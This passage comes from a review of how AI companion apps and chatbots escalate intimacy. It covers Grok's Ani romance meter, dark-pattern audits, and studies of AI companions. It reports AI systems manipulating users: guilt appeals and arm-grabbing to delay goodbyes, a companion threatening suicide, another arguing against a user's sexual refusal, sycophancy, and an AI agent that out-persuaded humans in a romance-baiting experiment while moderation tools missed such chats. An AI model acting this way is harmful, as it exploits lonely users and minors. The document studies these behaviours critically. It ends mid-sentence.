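Love bombing means overwhelming someone with affection and attention at the start of a relationship to gain influence over them. The term became known in the 1970s through the Unification Church, a new religious movement whose members were intensely friendly to potential recruits. It is now common in dating advice, but there is very little research on it. One of the few empirical studies, by Claire Strutzenberg and colleagues in 2017, surveyed 484 college students and appeared in a student research journal at the University of Arkansas. Students who reported more love-bombing behaviour also reported more narcissistic tendencies and lower self-esteem. The survey did not follow their partners, so it can't show whether the attention made anyone dependent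 or easier to exploit. Many happy couples also texted each other all day in their first week, and there is no established threshold at which such enthusiasm becomes love bombing.

### A language model in the fraudster's place

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build the kind of trust that romance-baiting relies on. They told participants that the study was about online relationships and involved chatting with two people over seven days. One of the two was actually an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model since superseded. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan based on fraudsters' methods, but the conversations remained platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment.

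Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more overall than the human partner (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher for reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants sent the AI most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". The AI persuaded 46% (roughly ten people) to install an app, while the human partner persuaded 18% (roughly four).

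The result is impressive for such an old model, but the comparison was not entirely even. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates what real fraudsters achieve. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some of the difference in compliance may reflect which app people found more useful. Nearly a third of those who enrolled dropped out, though for reasons unrelated to the study.

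For companion AI, the more important limitation is that both partners followed a staged plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the stages themselves built trust. An attentive AI with no plan might have done just as well. Participants also believed they were talking to a person, unlike most users of companion apps. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, although nearly all of those who had doubts during the week had dismissed them.

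Automated filters also struggled to distinguish this sort of trust-building from friendliness. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations through three commercial moderation tools, which checked each message separately. None of the tools correctly identified any of the conversations. The few messages they flagged were innocent, including a joke about someone's awkwardness that one tool classed as harassment. Individual messages in a long deception can be pleasant, so the exploitation may only be evident from the direction of the conversation.

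### Comparing these patterns with companion products

The first difference is how targets are chosen. Groomers look for children who seem lonely or neglected. Romance-baiting operators look for people who have money and want company, and drop those who remain sceptical. A companion app is open to anyone, and users mostly choose it themselves. But its users may include many lonely people, and a company can profit from them without trying to identify them. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that developers have explicitly optimised at least one companion, XiaoIce, for engagement. A system adjusted to whatever keeps people talking could work best on those who find it hardest to stop, even if nobody intended that.

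Speed is a poor test of exploitation. Fraudsters declare love early, and many of the men whom Powell and colleagues studied didn't try to form a relationship at all. A companion persona that expresses adoration from its first message looks much like love bombing, while a slower level system looks more like the textbook stages of grooming. Good relationships can also develop at either pace. It matters more whether the other person can slow things down, and whether anything bad happens when they do.

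Abusers isolate people in ways that companion software mostly can't. An abusive partner may check phone calls or forbid visits, and a groomer separates the child from family and friends. But software could discourage other relationships, for example through a jealous character, and long private conversations can take up time that would otherwise go to friends. Users may also keep the relationship secret without being told to, because they expect ridicule. All of these may shrink a user's social life, but the long conversations and the secrecy involve no attempt to cut the user off from others.

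The user's age makes a large difference to how far the comparison with desensitisation holds. Groomers introduce sexual talk or touch gradually so that a child comes to accept what they would have refused at the start. A companion that unlocks erotic content in stages follows a similar sequence. For an adult who downloaded it for erotic role-play, though, the sequence may just be suspense, and there may have been no resistance to wear down. A child can't consent to erotic role-play, so moving them gradually into sexual conversation is harmful whatever the developer intended. Knox and colleagues cite reporting that Meta's internal chatbot rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children.

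A romance fraudster takes money for a relationship that does not exist, whereas a companion company usually charges a published price for a service it provides. The two are more alike when the character seems to want the user to buy something, as Replika's avatar does. The user then has two reasons to pay, to get the item and to avoid disappointing the character. A groomer exploits a child for his own sexual gratification, whereas a companion has no sexual desires and the company makes money from the user's sexual desires.

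Leaving an abusive partner can be dangerous, and it may mean losing a home or facing a custody dispute. A fraud victim has to accept that the lover never existed and that the money is probably gone. Deleting an app takes seconds, but some users find it painful. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt "guilt and shame" about abandoning their companion, and argue that these relationships lack natural endpoints. A companion doesn't grow old, move to another city or lose interest, so the user has to decide to end things, perhaps while the character pleads with them to stay. Knox and colleagues present their account of how this causes harm as hypotheses to test.

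### Where the likeness fails

The most common objection to the comparison is that an AI companion has no intent. A groomer knows what he is preparing the child for, but a language model may produce affectionate text without anyone having planned to exploit the user. This separates many companion products from grooming, which by definition aims at abuse or exploitation.

A model's lack of intentions doesn't settle every case, because the one sending the messages may not be the one who planned the exploitation. The trafficked workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had copied and pasted affectionate messages for bosses who would take the money. The fraud was still deliberate, even though the workers were unwilling. Likewise, if a company knowingly designed a character to exploit lonely people, the model's lack of intentions would not excuse the company. Critics would need evidence about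 the company's decisions, such as internal documents or tests that it ran and ignored, because the character's behaviour could have come from a script, from training on romantic fiction or from the user's own requests.

Physical power is another difference, and it weakens the comparison with coercive control most. Stark's account depends on a man who can hit, follow or lock someone out, and much of traumatic bonding depends on fear of such a man. A companion cannot do any of these things. Online groomers can do serious harm without being physically present, since five of the eight young people in the study by Whittle and colleagues never met their abuser for sexual contact. But some of those abusers could threaten or blackmail their victims. A companion company may hold equally private material, but the situations would be comparable only if it used that material as a threat.

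Finally, companion users usually sought the relationship out. Many victims of romance fraud also joined dating sites to meet someone, but they were deceived about who was writing to them and why. A user who knows that the character is software, understands the prices and wants a romance that develops slowly has not been deceived in that way. They may grow more attached than they expected, but people also take that risk when they fall in love with each other.

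## How do products build escalation in?

People were buying slow fictional romances long before language models existed. Japanese studios began making dating simulation games in the early 1990s. In Konami's *Tokimeki Memorial* (1994), the player is a boy who has three years of high school to win over a classmate. Each girl has an affection value that rises when he takes her out or gives an answer she likes, and a friend tells him roughly how the girls feel about him. If he neglects one for too long, she gets upset, and the gossip damages his standing with the others. The game ends at graduation, when a girl may confess her love.

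Later games tied the romance to real dates and times. Konami's *LovePlus* (2009) continued after the confession and could follow the console's clock, so a date arranged for Sunday afternoon took place on Sunday afternoon. *Mystic Messenger* (2016), from the Korean studio Cheritz, opened chats at set hours over eleven days, including some in the middle of the night. Players who missed a chat could spend in-game currency to join it late.

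Affection meters, appointments and paid catch-up predate companion AI. But Konami sold *Tokimeki Memorial* as a finished game that ends at graduation, and earned nothing extra if a buyer played it every night for a year. A companion app has no set ending and usually earns more the longer its users stay.

### Ani's affection score

Grok's best-known companion is Ani, an animated blonde woman in a short black dress who speaks aloud, dances and flirts. xAI launched her on 14 July 2025. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes her behaviour as in the style of Japanese dating simulators and reports that Elon Musk personally oversaw her creation. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend* that xAI was hiring an engineer for "waifus", fictional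 characters whom fans treat as romantic partners. xAI evidently knew the genre, though neither report identifies a game that it copied.

The most detailed account of Ani's scoring is *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, in which the GitHub user cyoungberg posted what appear to be the app's settings. The copy is undated and xAI has not confirmed it, but two other sources lend it some credibility. Its description of Ani closely matches a separately posted copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for Ani and other characters. The scoring rules have less support than the character description because they appear only in cyoungberg's copy.

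According to those settings, a "romance meter" runs from 0 to 100. A language model adds or subtracts points based on the conversation. The score puts the relationship into one of five states: zero, neutral, interested, attracted and intimate. Each state changes Ani's voice, from "a bit of sad voice" at the bottom to a "sexy velvety voice" at 76 points and above. The model grades the user against three sets of rules, which become more sexual as the relationship advances.

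| What the user does | Neutral rules | Interested rules | Intimate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows kindness, creativity and curiosity about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Opens up about their life, hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes sexual compliments or raises sexual topics | No reward listed | No reward listed | +5 to +10 |
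| Behaves inappropriately for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | Not listed |

Some of the scoring is a reasonable lesson in courtship. Users gain points for kindness and curiosity, and lose them for rushing things and for rudeness at every stage. The meter also awards a few points for self-disclosure, which deepened without any reward in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. Under the neutral rules, confiding a hardship earns at most three points, while a light romantic comment earns at least five.

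The meter also climbs quickly. Someone who starts at 6 points, the bottom of the neutral state, needs 70 more to reach the intimate state. If the rules for the interested state apply from 35 points until then, 7 to 13 well-received romantic comments would be enough. The settings include no daily limit. This fits the account in Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, which records users posting pictures of Ani in lingerie on the day Musk announced her.

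### What the levels unlock

Accounts differ on the level at which Ani becomes sexual. In cyoungberg's copy, a button marked "Hot", which prompts her to change her outfit, stays locked until level 3. One user in Know Your Meme's account claimed to have found a "spicy" mode at level 5. The fan page *grok companion valentine* puts the outfit change for Grok's male companion at "Level 5 or so". xAI may have changed the threshold, or people may have counted differently. The "Hot" button requires 200 experience points, twice the maximum on the romance meter, so the levels seem to use a different count from the five states.

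The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the level controlled Ani's clothes but not the conversation. Both copies of Ani's instructions tell the model to be sexually explicit and to "initiate most of the time", and neither sets a minimum score for this. *xAI Ani System Prompt* includes that instruction alongside the "happy, curious voice" that cyoungberg's settings assign to the neutral state. A user at that stage could therefore lose points for being too forward, even though the model had been told to be forward with them. Desmarais reports that an employee of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, got sexual statements from Ani with "minimal testing" before turning on the spicy mode.

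The romance also starts at an advanced stage. The instructions make Ani the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. She expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and is extremely jealous and possessive. The instructions also tell the model to talk as though it had just met the user, which is hard to reconcile with an established relationship. Another line tells it to avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, because the question "feels unnatural". Asking that question is one of the ordinary ways people slow the pace of intimacy with each other.

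In practice, users seem not to have had to earn Ani's affection, though the meter gave them something to collect. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, Ani called the reporter her "favorite person" when he first opened the app. She responded with endearments and innuendo whether his messages were enthusiastic or half-hearted. When he came back after a break, she told him, "Time moves so slowly when you're not here." He could still change the subject, and eventually got her to rank the Teletubbies.

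xAI has a commercial reason to keep sexual rewards in the product. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, covers a report that put sexual and other "not safe for work" uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure is for Grok as a whole, so it doesn't reveal how many people work their way up Ani's levels.

The level system remained after the launch, but evidence on its current form is limited. An anonymous reviewer at AI Companion Blog, whose diary runs to May 2026, describes five levels and scores of −10 to +15 for each message, based on a log of roughly 600 messages. The reviewer calls the system the "most addictive design choice" in any companion app they had tested. Some of the blog's figures match those in cyoungberg's copy, which could mean that the rules had not changed or that the reviewer had read them there. There seems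 to be no later public test that establishes what each level unlocks.

### Testing Grok with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) provides firmer evidence because its testers used the product. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, they set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tested Grok's iPhone app, its website and its account on X. They used free and paid plans, turned the app's Kids Mode on and off, and sometimes gave a false age. They tested text, voice, images, video and companions. They didn't try to get around safeguards with sophisticated techniques that most teenagers wouldn't know.

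They found that spending time talking to a companion, and doing things the companion "likes", raised the relationship level. The streaks that unlock clothes usually count consecutive days of use, unlike the romance meter in cyoungberg's settings, which a user can fill in an evening. The companions also sent push notifications that invited users to continue conversations, including sexual ones. A teenager could get one of these messages during a maths lesson and already have a streak to keep up that evening.

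At launch, Grok told Desmarais that Ani's sexual mode required age authentication. Common Sense Media's testers found no age check on the website, and the app accepted any birth date they typed in. Users who said they were under 18 were supposed to get only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the voices of the adult companions and produced explicit sexual content, even with Kids Mode on.

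Good Rudi's drift was a serious failure, but probably not a planned stage in a relationship. The instructions for the child-friendly panda in cyoungberg's copy describe a storyteller who speaks to children in simple language, and they contain nothing about romance. The switch to other characters' voices also suggests that the app was mixing up its personas. If so, a child could experience something very like the gradual sexualisation used by groomers without anyone having designed it, and removing the level system would not have prevented it.

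Common Sense Media's testers saw companion features that encourage people to return, which is good evidence of what the product rewards. The organization concludes that xAI designed these features to create dependency, but the testers did not measure dependency in anyone or examine xAI's reasons. It also does not report how many conversations the testers had with Good Rudi, how many went wrong, or how quickly.

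### What the Dublin audit counted

The audit by Rauh and colleagues, most of whom work at Trinity College Dublin, is more systematic. From a list of over 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users that simulate relationships and let people customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher went through each app on a factory-reset Android phone and recorded the screen.

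The walk-through had three rounds. In the first, the researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, they explored everything available without paying, including the settings, shops and games, and sent a few messages. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the cancellation steps. They also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and then went back. The whole team annotated the recordings of the first round, and two researchers independently annotated each app in the second and third.

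The researchers looked mainly for dark patterns, which they define as interfaces that steer choices or information in ways that benefit the designer and disadvantage the user, whether or not the designer intended it. They found 87 cases involving information, such as a hidden price or a false claim about a character's memory, and 100 involving choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Another 89 cases fitted neither category.

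| App | Relationship levels | Currency for daily use | Information | Choices | Other | Total dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Yes | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | No | No | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | No | No | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |

The totals are a poor measure of escalation. Nomi has no levels, games or shop, yet it has almost as many dark patterns as Paradot, which awards relationship points. The totals also count each annotation once, whether it concerns a badly placed button or a feature that shapes months of use. The second and third columns are more informative. In this small group, the three apps with relationship levels are also the three that reward regular visits by giving users currency the first time they open the app each day.

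The apps had other ways to bring people back. Linky and Paradot rewarded users with currency for switching on notifications, and Linky then sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive. Linky also placed its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the prices too. The two apps without daily rewards still used what game researchers call "playing by appointment", nudging people to return with, for example, proactive notifications or a character who expressed worry when the user had been away.

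Paradot told users that the character was forming memories, but showed them an offer to upgrade when they tapped to read them. This differs from charging for a new outfit, because the memories presumably come from what the user has already confided. In terms of Rusbult's investment model, Paradot let users build up something they would hate to lose and then charged them to see it.

Replika's character kept a diary of what it had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues thought some entries primed users to discuss particular topics and reveal more about themselves. Such entries could deepen a relationship without a score, although a user might simply enjoy reading them.

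### Is a locked level a dark pattern?

The annotators disagreed over 11 of the 89 cases in the "other" category, or 12%, about twice their average rate. One thing they disputed was whether making features depend on the user's level is a dark pattern, or a common design that only sometimes becomes one.

Their definition requires a dark pattern to harm the user, so it doesn't settle whether a level system is one. If a level system leads someone to chat for another half hour, the harm is hard to identify if they enjoy it, but clear if they were tired and stayed only because the bar was nearly full. The screen looks the same in both cases, so annotators watching a recording cannot tell them apart.

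They also argued about a character that turned a conversation sexual when the user had been talking about something else. Some saw this as a tactic to escalate the relationship, and others thought it was acceptable if the user had set the character to be "flirty". The second view seems right for an adult who chose that setting knowing what it did, but not if the app made every character flirty by default.

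Rauh and colleagues criticise levels, which they describe as a system of incentives for simulating a relationship, with monetisation as the end goal. They also argue that such features contradict the claim that these apps let people practise realistic social interaction. This second argument is persuasive, because friends don't award each other points, but it is weaker against an app that advertises itself as a romantic game.

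Users complained more about poor performance than about manipulative choices. The team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews and, for each app and type of problem, checked the 20 reviews that best matched the problem's description. On average, 13.6 of the 20 reviews checked for poor performance described problems such as crashes or forgetful characters, while 6.2 of the 20 checked for manipulative choices described them. Reviewers praised human-like design more often than they complained about it. These figures may understate objections to dark patterns, because people often fail to notice such patterns and reviewers rarely use researchers' terms for them.

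The audit has limits besides its short sessions. The testers registered as a man looking for a woman, which may have affected the sexual content they saw, and they studied the apps' design rather than its effects on users.

### Card draws in XingYe

Levels are predictable, at least when an app shows the next threshold, but some products also add an element of chance. In Linky's "gacha" games, named after Japanese machines that dispense a random toy, users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity.

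XingYe, a Chinese companion platform from MiniMax, combines such draws with the relationship. *Gamifying intimacy* (Ge and Hu, 2025) describes how users create and customise companions, then move through tiers and collect gacha-style rewards. Users can also trade the AI characters, so a companion that someone made for affection may become something to sell. Ge and Hu argue that the design makes affection "efficient, quantifiable and achievement-oriented".

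The research on unpredictable rewards applies better to card draws than to kind replies. A user may get a rare card on the first draw or still not have it after fifty, and after each failure the next draw might succeed. If the card shows the character the user loves, they may want to see it because of the relationship as well as the game.

Ge and Hu spent nine months on autoethnography, using the platform and analysing their own experience. They had far more time with the product than the Dublin team did, and long-term progression is difficult to study otherwise from outside the company. But two scholars of digital culture may not react as a lonely 19-year-old would, and nobody can estimate from their experience how many users draw cards compulsively. Ge and Hu also see users as active participants who treat the relationship as both work and play. Their article appeared in April 2025, and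 XingYe may have changed since. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled their companion apps to comply with a rule that took effect in July 2026.

### How points become a timetable

The following invented level system uses the same kinds of parts. A character's affection starts at zero. At 50 points she uses a pet name, at 150 she sends voice messages, and at 350 she becomes the user's girlfriend. Each message earns one point, up to 25 points a day.

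A user who collects the maximum every day gets the pet name on day 2 (50 ÷ 25), the voice messages on day 6 (150 ÷ 25) and the girlfriend on day 14 (350 ÷ 25). The first reward comes while the user is deciding whether to keep the app, and the wait then doubles each time, from two days to four to eight.

Without the cap, an enthusiastic user could send 350 messages over a weekend and finish. With it, the 26th message of the day earns nothing, however heartfelt it is. Two weeks of short visits will complete the sequence and a single long night will not, so the cap moves the reward from talking a lot to coming back often. The same 14 visits produce very different dates if the user spreads them out:

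| Pattern of use in the invented app | Pet name | Voice messages | Girlfriend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Day 2 | Day 6 | Day 14 |
| Every other day | Day 3 | Day 11 | Day 27 |
| Once a week | Day 8 | Day 36 | Day 92 |
| Every other day, losing 10 points for each day missed | Day 5 | Day 19 | Day 45 |

The last row adds a penalty for absence, much like the one for neglecting classmates in *Tokimeki Memorial*. The user now needs 23 visits instead of 14, because each day off cancels part of the gain from the previous visit. A streak that resets after one missed day works similarly. Both give the user a reason to open the app on an evening when they don't particularly want to talk.

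There is some evidence that visible progress motivates people. In a study published in 2006, Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze gave loyalty cards to 300 car wash customers. Half the cards needed eight stamps for a free wash. The others needed ten but came with two already filled in, so both groups had to buy eight washes. Of the customers with the head start, 34% completed the card, compared with 19% of the others. Ran Kivetz and colleagues found in the same year that members of a café reward scheme bought coffee more often as they approached a free cup and slowed down after earning it. An app can shorten that lull by displaying the next level as soon as the user reaches the last one. These findings may not apply to romance, though, because someone who loves a character may come back with or without a progress bar.

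The cap also lets the company sell a way around it. Suppose the invented app charges $5 for 100 points, which do not count towards the daily limit. On day 6 the user has 150 points and is 200 short of the last stage, when the character becomes their girlfriend. They can return for eight more days or pay $10 to reach that stage the same evening. The company sets both the length of the wait and the price of skipping it, which here is $1.25 a day. If it raised the last threshold from 350 to 550 points, skipping the wait would cost this user $20, although the character would be the same.

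Real products divide these parts up differently. Ani's published settings have no daily cap, but her streaks reward users for returning each day. Lovey-Dovey limits messages through a daily allowance of jams. Replika sold the romantic stage directly. An adult may prefer any of these to a character who offers everything at once, because waiting is part of the pleasure of a slow romance. A novel can also delay the first kiss, but its reader doesn't have to come back on fourteen separate days to reach it or pay extra to skip ahead.

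## What do companions do in conversation to deepen the bond and delay goodbye?

A character can deepen a relationship through what it writes, without a score or a shop. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in one. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat history, mostly screenshots they chose in response to prompts about key moments, such as a bedtime conversation.

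Five of the 16 had romantic relationships with general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, had been discussing a topic with a chatbot when it wrote an essay on the subject and added, "Thanks to my human partner." When she asked what it had just written, it replied, "Well, would you be willing?", and she said yes. A man who used ChatGPT recalled that his companion sometimes flirted with him before they were a couple. In one scene he had set up, they were sleeping in separate rooms when the model had her run over and climb into his bed.

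### What the young adults described

Chen and Hiniker group their findings into manufactured intimacy, co-dependency and violated boundaries. Manufactured intimacy includes sudden proposals, constant validation and claims to be real. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust it more and ask its opinion more often. A DeepSeek companion told its user that its existence was "simply the truth".

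Some users enjoyed such claims without believing them. A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photo of where she was, and he recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which she found. He then claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew this was made up but felt less lonely anyway.

Co-dependency, in Chen and Hiniker's sense, begins when the companion seems to need the user. A student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant's companion repeatedly asked her in the mornings whether she really loved him, and expressed disbelief when she swore that she did.

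Companions also kept conversations going with follow-up questions. When a Grok user said his companion's words had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. But not every companion pulled its user away from other people. One told a young woman that she should go out and talk to others, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

It is harder to defend companions that violate users' boundaries. When one woman objected that her companion turned every topic sexual, it replied that their relationship "had already reached that stage", using the idea of stages to argue against her refusal. Another woman's companion told her to change her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a novel the woman hadn't read.

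A third woman's AI boyfriend would block her angrily after an argument, and she had to win him back. This quickly used up her free messages, "and then you have to pay for more."

Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, dark patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. An older example is a pop-up that makes declining an offer feel like letting someone down. The quarrel fits the definition well because the user pays to repair a relationship that the character damaged. But the interviews can't show that the company planned it, because a quarrelsome character would use up a daily allowance even if nobody had thought about sales.

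A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common these behaviors are. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants were asked for memorable moments, so they were more likely to mention a threat of suicide than ordinary conversations. Short excerpts also omit most of what the user had written in the preceding weeks, which influences the model's replies.

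### Sending every model the same messages

Kaffee and colleagues built INTIMA to compare models by sending them all the same messages. They searched Reddit's ChatGPT forum for posts containing the word "companion", found 698, and selected 53 that described a relationship in detail. From these they listed recurring themes, such as naming the AI, grieving, or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote messages that a user might send on 31 of those themes. After the researchers discarded a few poor ones, 368 test messages remained.

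Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each answered every message once. A fifth model, Qwen-3, graded the answers for four traits that reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like expression, attempts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that the AI is better than people. It also checked for four traits that set boundaries, such as refusing a human role or encouraging the user to turn to friends or professionals.

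All four models reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. The difference was largest for Gemma-3 and smallest for Phi-4. The least common way of reinforcing companionship was to suggest that the AI was better than people. Many answers both reinforced companionship and set boundaries. When a user told Gemma-3 that it was the only one who understood them, it replied that this meant "*so* much" to it, then added that an AI doesn't experience things as humans do.

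Kaffee and colleagues are most concerned that boundaries seemed to weaken as users became more vulnerable. Claude fit this pattern better than o3-mini did. It was the most likely model to refuse a human role when a user brought up love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when a user disclosed a problem such as depression, while o3-mini set more. Whether setting few boundaries is a fault depends partly on what one wants from the reply. When a user mentioned anxiety and depression, Phi-4 suggested a mental health professional, and Claude assured the user that it was "completely okay to not be okay right now". Many people would prefer a reply like Claude's from a friend, but some of them would need the suggestion to see a professional.

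Each INTIMA test consists of one message and one reply, so it can detect an invitation to closeness but not escalation. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that these behaviours emerge from the training that turns a language model into an assistant, but they did not test any models from before that training, so this is a reasonable guess. The four models they tested are now well behind current ones.

Several tests from 2026 use newer models or longer conversations. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports on 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the next message declined it, and the researchers counted the refusals before the chatbot stopped recommending it. Companies' flagship models were among both the quickest and the slowest to stop. All four Claude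 models were among the quickest, which is at least consistent with INTIMA's result for an older Claude model. But stopping can mean accepting the user's answer, so it doesn't show an attempt to replace other help.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, separates warmth from useful support, such as knowing when to challenge someone. Models made for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. The leading general models also failed more often on substance than on warmth. The benchmark's criteria for a good companion include knowing when deeper disclosure "should be earned", so it does not count gradual closeness as a fault.

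In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) gave 32 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety and avoidance in close relationships. They then tested selected models in longer conversations, including conflicts with a friend or partner. These conversations are necessary because a model could describe itself as secure and still plead with a user to stay.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks replies for cliffhangers, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, and invitations to come back soon, but it counts none of these if the user has explicitly asked for a companion. This exemption is fair to an adult who wants a chatty friend, since friends normally say things like "come back anytime". But it also covers replies that make users feel guilty for spending a weekend elsewhere, and asking for a companion doesn't imply wanting that.

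### How a bond can deepen without a script

The transcript alone cannot show why ChatGPT's character climbs into a user's bed. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some with much more evidence than others.

One cause of flattery is training on approval. Developers usually refine a chatbot by collecting people's judgements of its replies and training it to give more of the kind they prefer. If people prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter without being told to. Knox and colleagues cite research showing that even carefully collected judgements from professional raters encourage this. They also describe a 2025 update to GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become so agreeable that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

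There is good evidence that users' approval can make a model too agreeable. Approval may also teach a model to claim love or loneliness, since a user might well give a thumbs-up to "I missed you". But this is an inference, because the research that Knox and colleagues cite concerned flattery and agreement.

A company could also train a model on how long people stay or whether they return, as XiaoIce's developers did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that such training would favour romance. The researchers examined chat logs in which some people had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, allowing for how far into the conversation the message came. Conversations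 also ran longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

This is a correlation, and people who are falling in love probably talk for longer whatever the chatbot writes. But if a company trained its model to imitate its longest conversations, the training data would contain a lot of romance, whether or not the romance had made those conversations longer. There is no evidence in the logs that any company has done this.

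Knox and colleagues hypothesize that companions' possessiveness may also come partly from fiction and role-play, because language models learn from novels and forum posts full of jealous lovers. Their most striking example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told the married reporter Kevin Roose that he didn't love his wife and was in love with the chatbot. Microsoft was offering a search assistant and had no obvious reason to want this, so the case is good evidence that a model can turn possessive without a commercial plan. It doesn't show which training text was responsible. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model, one without romantic fiction, and giving both the same conversations.

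A model may also follow the user's lead. It writes what fits the conversation so far, so a tender message makes a tender reply more likely, and that reply then influences the next one. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) cites experiments in which models abandoned their position under sustained pressure from a user, and did so more as conversations grew longer. A chatbot that at first declines to be someone's girlfriend might likewise agree later, though applying the finding about positions to romance is an inference.

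A model told to be cold can become warmer during a long conversation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models with a cold persona over 100 turns, and all three became more empathetic and more human-like. Models with a sarcastic persona also softened, though Gemini 2.5 Flash changed less than the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The researchers compared these conversations with each model's usual behaviour and found the models drifting back towards it.

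This is the most direct evidence that a companion can grow warmer without a score or script causing it to. It also limits how much mirroring can explain, since the models moved towards their own defaults. However, they drifted only as far as ordinary chatbot friendliness, which is much less intimate than a marriage proposal.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

A goodbye is convenient to study because the user has made clear that they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises the audit that found guilt appeals in companion apps, along with a series of experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues. For the audit, they collected 200 farewells from each of six apps, 1,200 in all. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a character and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers classified the character's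 reply.

They found six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- claiming that the departure hurts the character
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- holding the user back in words, as in "*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave*".

Across five companion apps, characters used at least one tactic to delay goodbye in an average of 37.4% of farewells. This figure should replace the 43% often given in earlier reports, which comes from a previous version of the paper. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, used none, and including it lowers the rate to 31% across all 1,200 farewells.

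The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so a user doesn't need a long relationship to encounter them. De Freitas and his colleagues think Flourish behaved differently because its makers designed it for users' wellbeing rather than retention. That is plausible, but Flourish is one app and may differ in other ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A possessive character might grab someone's arm because its creator wrote it that way, and the audit couldn't separate the character's influence from the app's.

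In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then said goodbye, and the chatbot replied either neutrally or with a tactic to delay their exit. Participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated, among other things, how likely they were to stop using it. The table combines the results with the audit.

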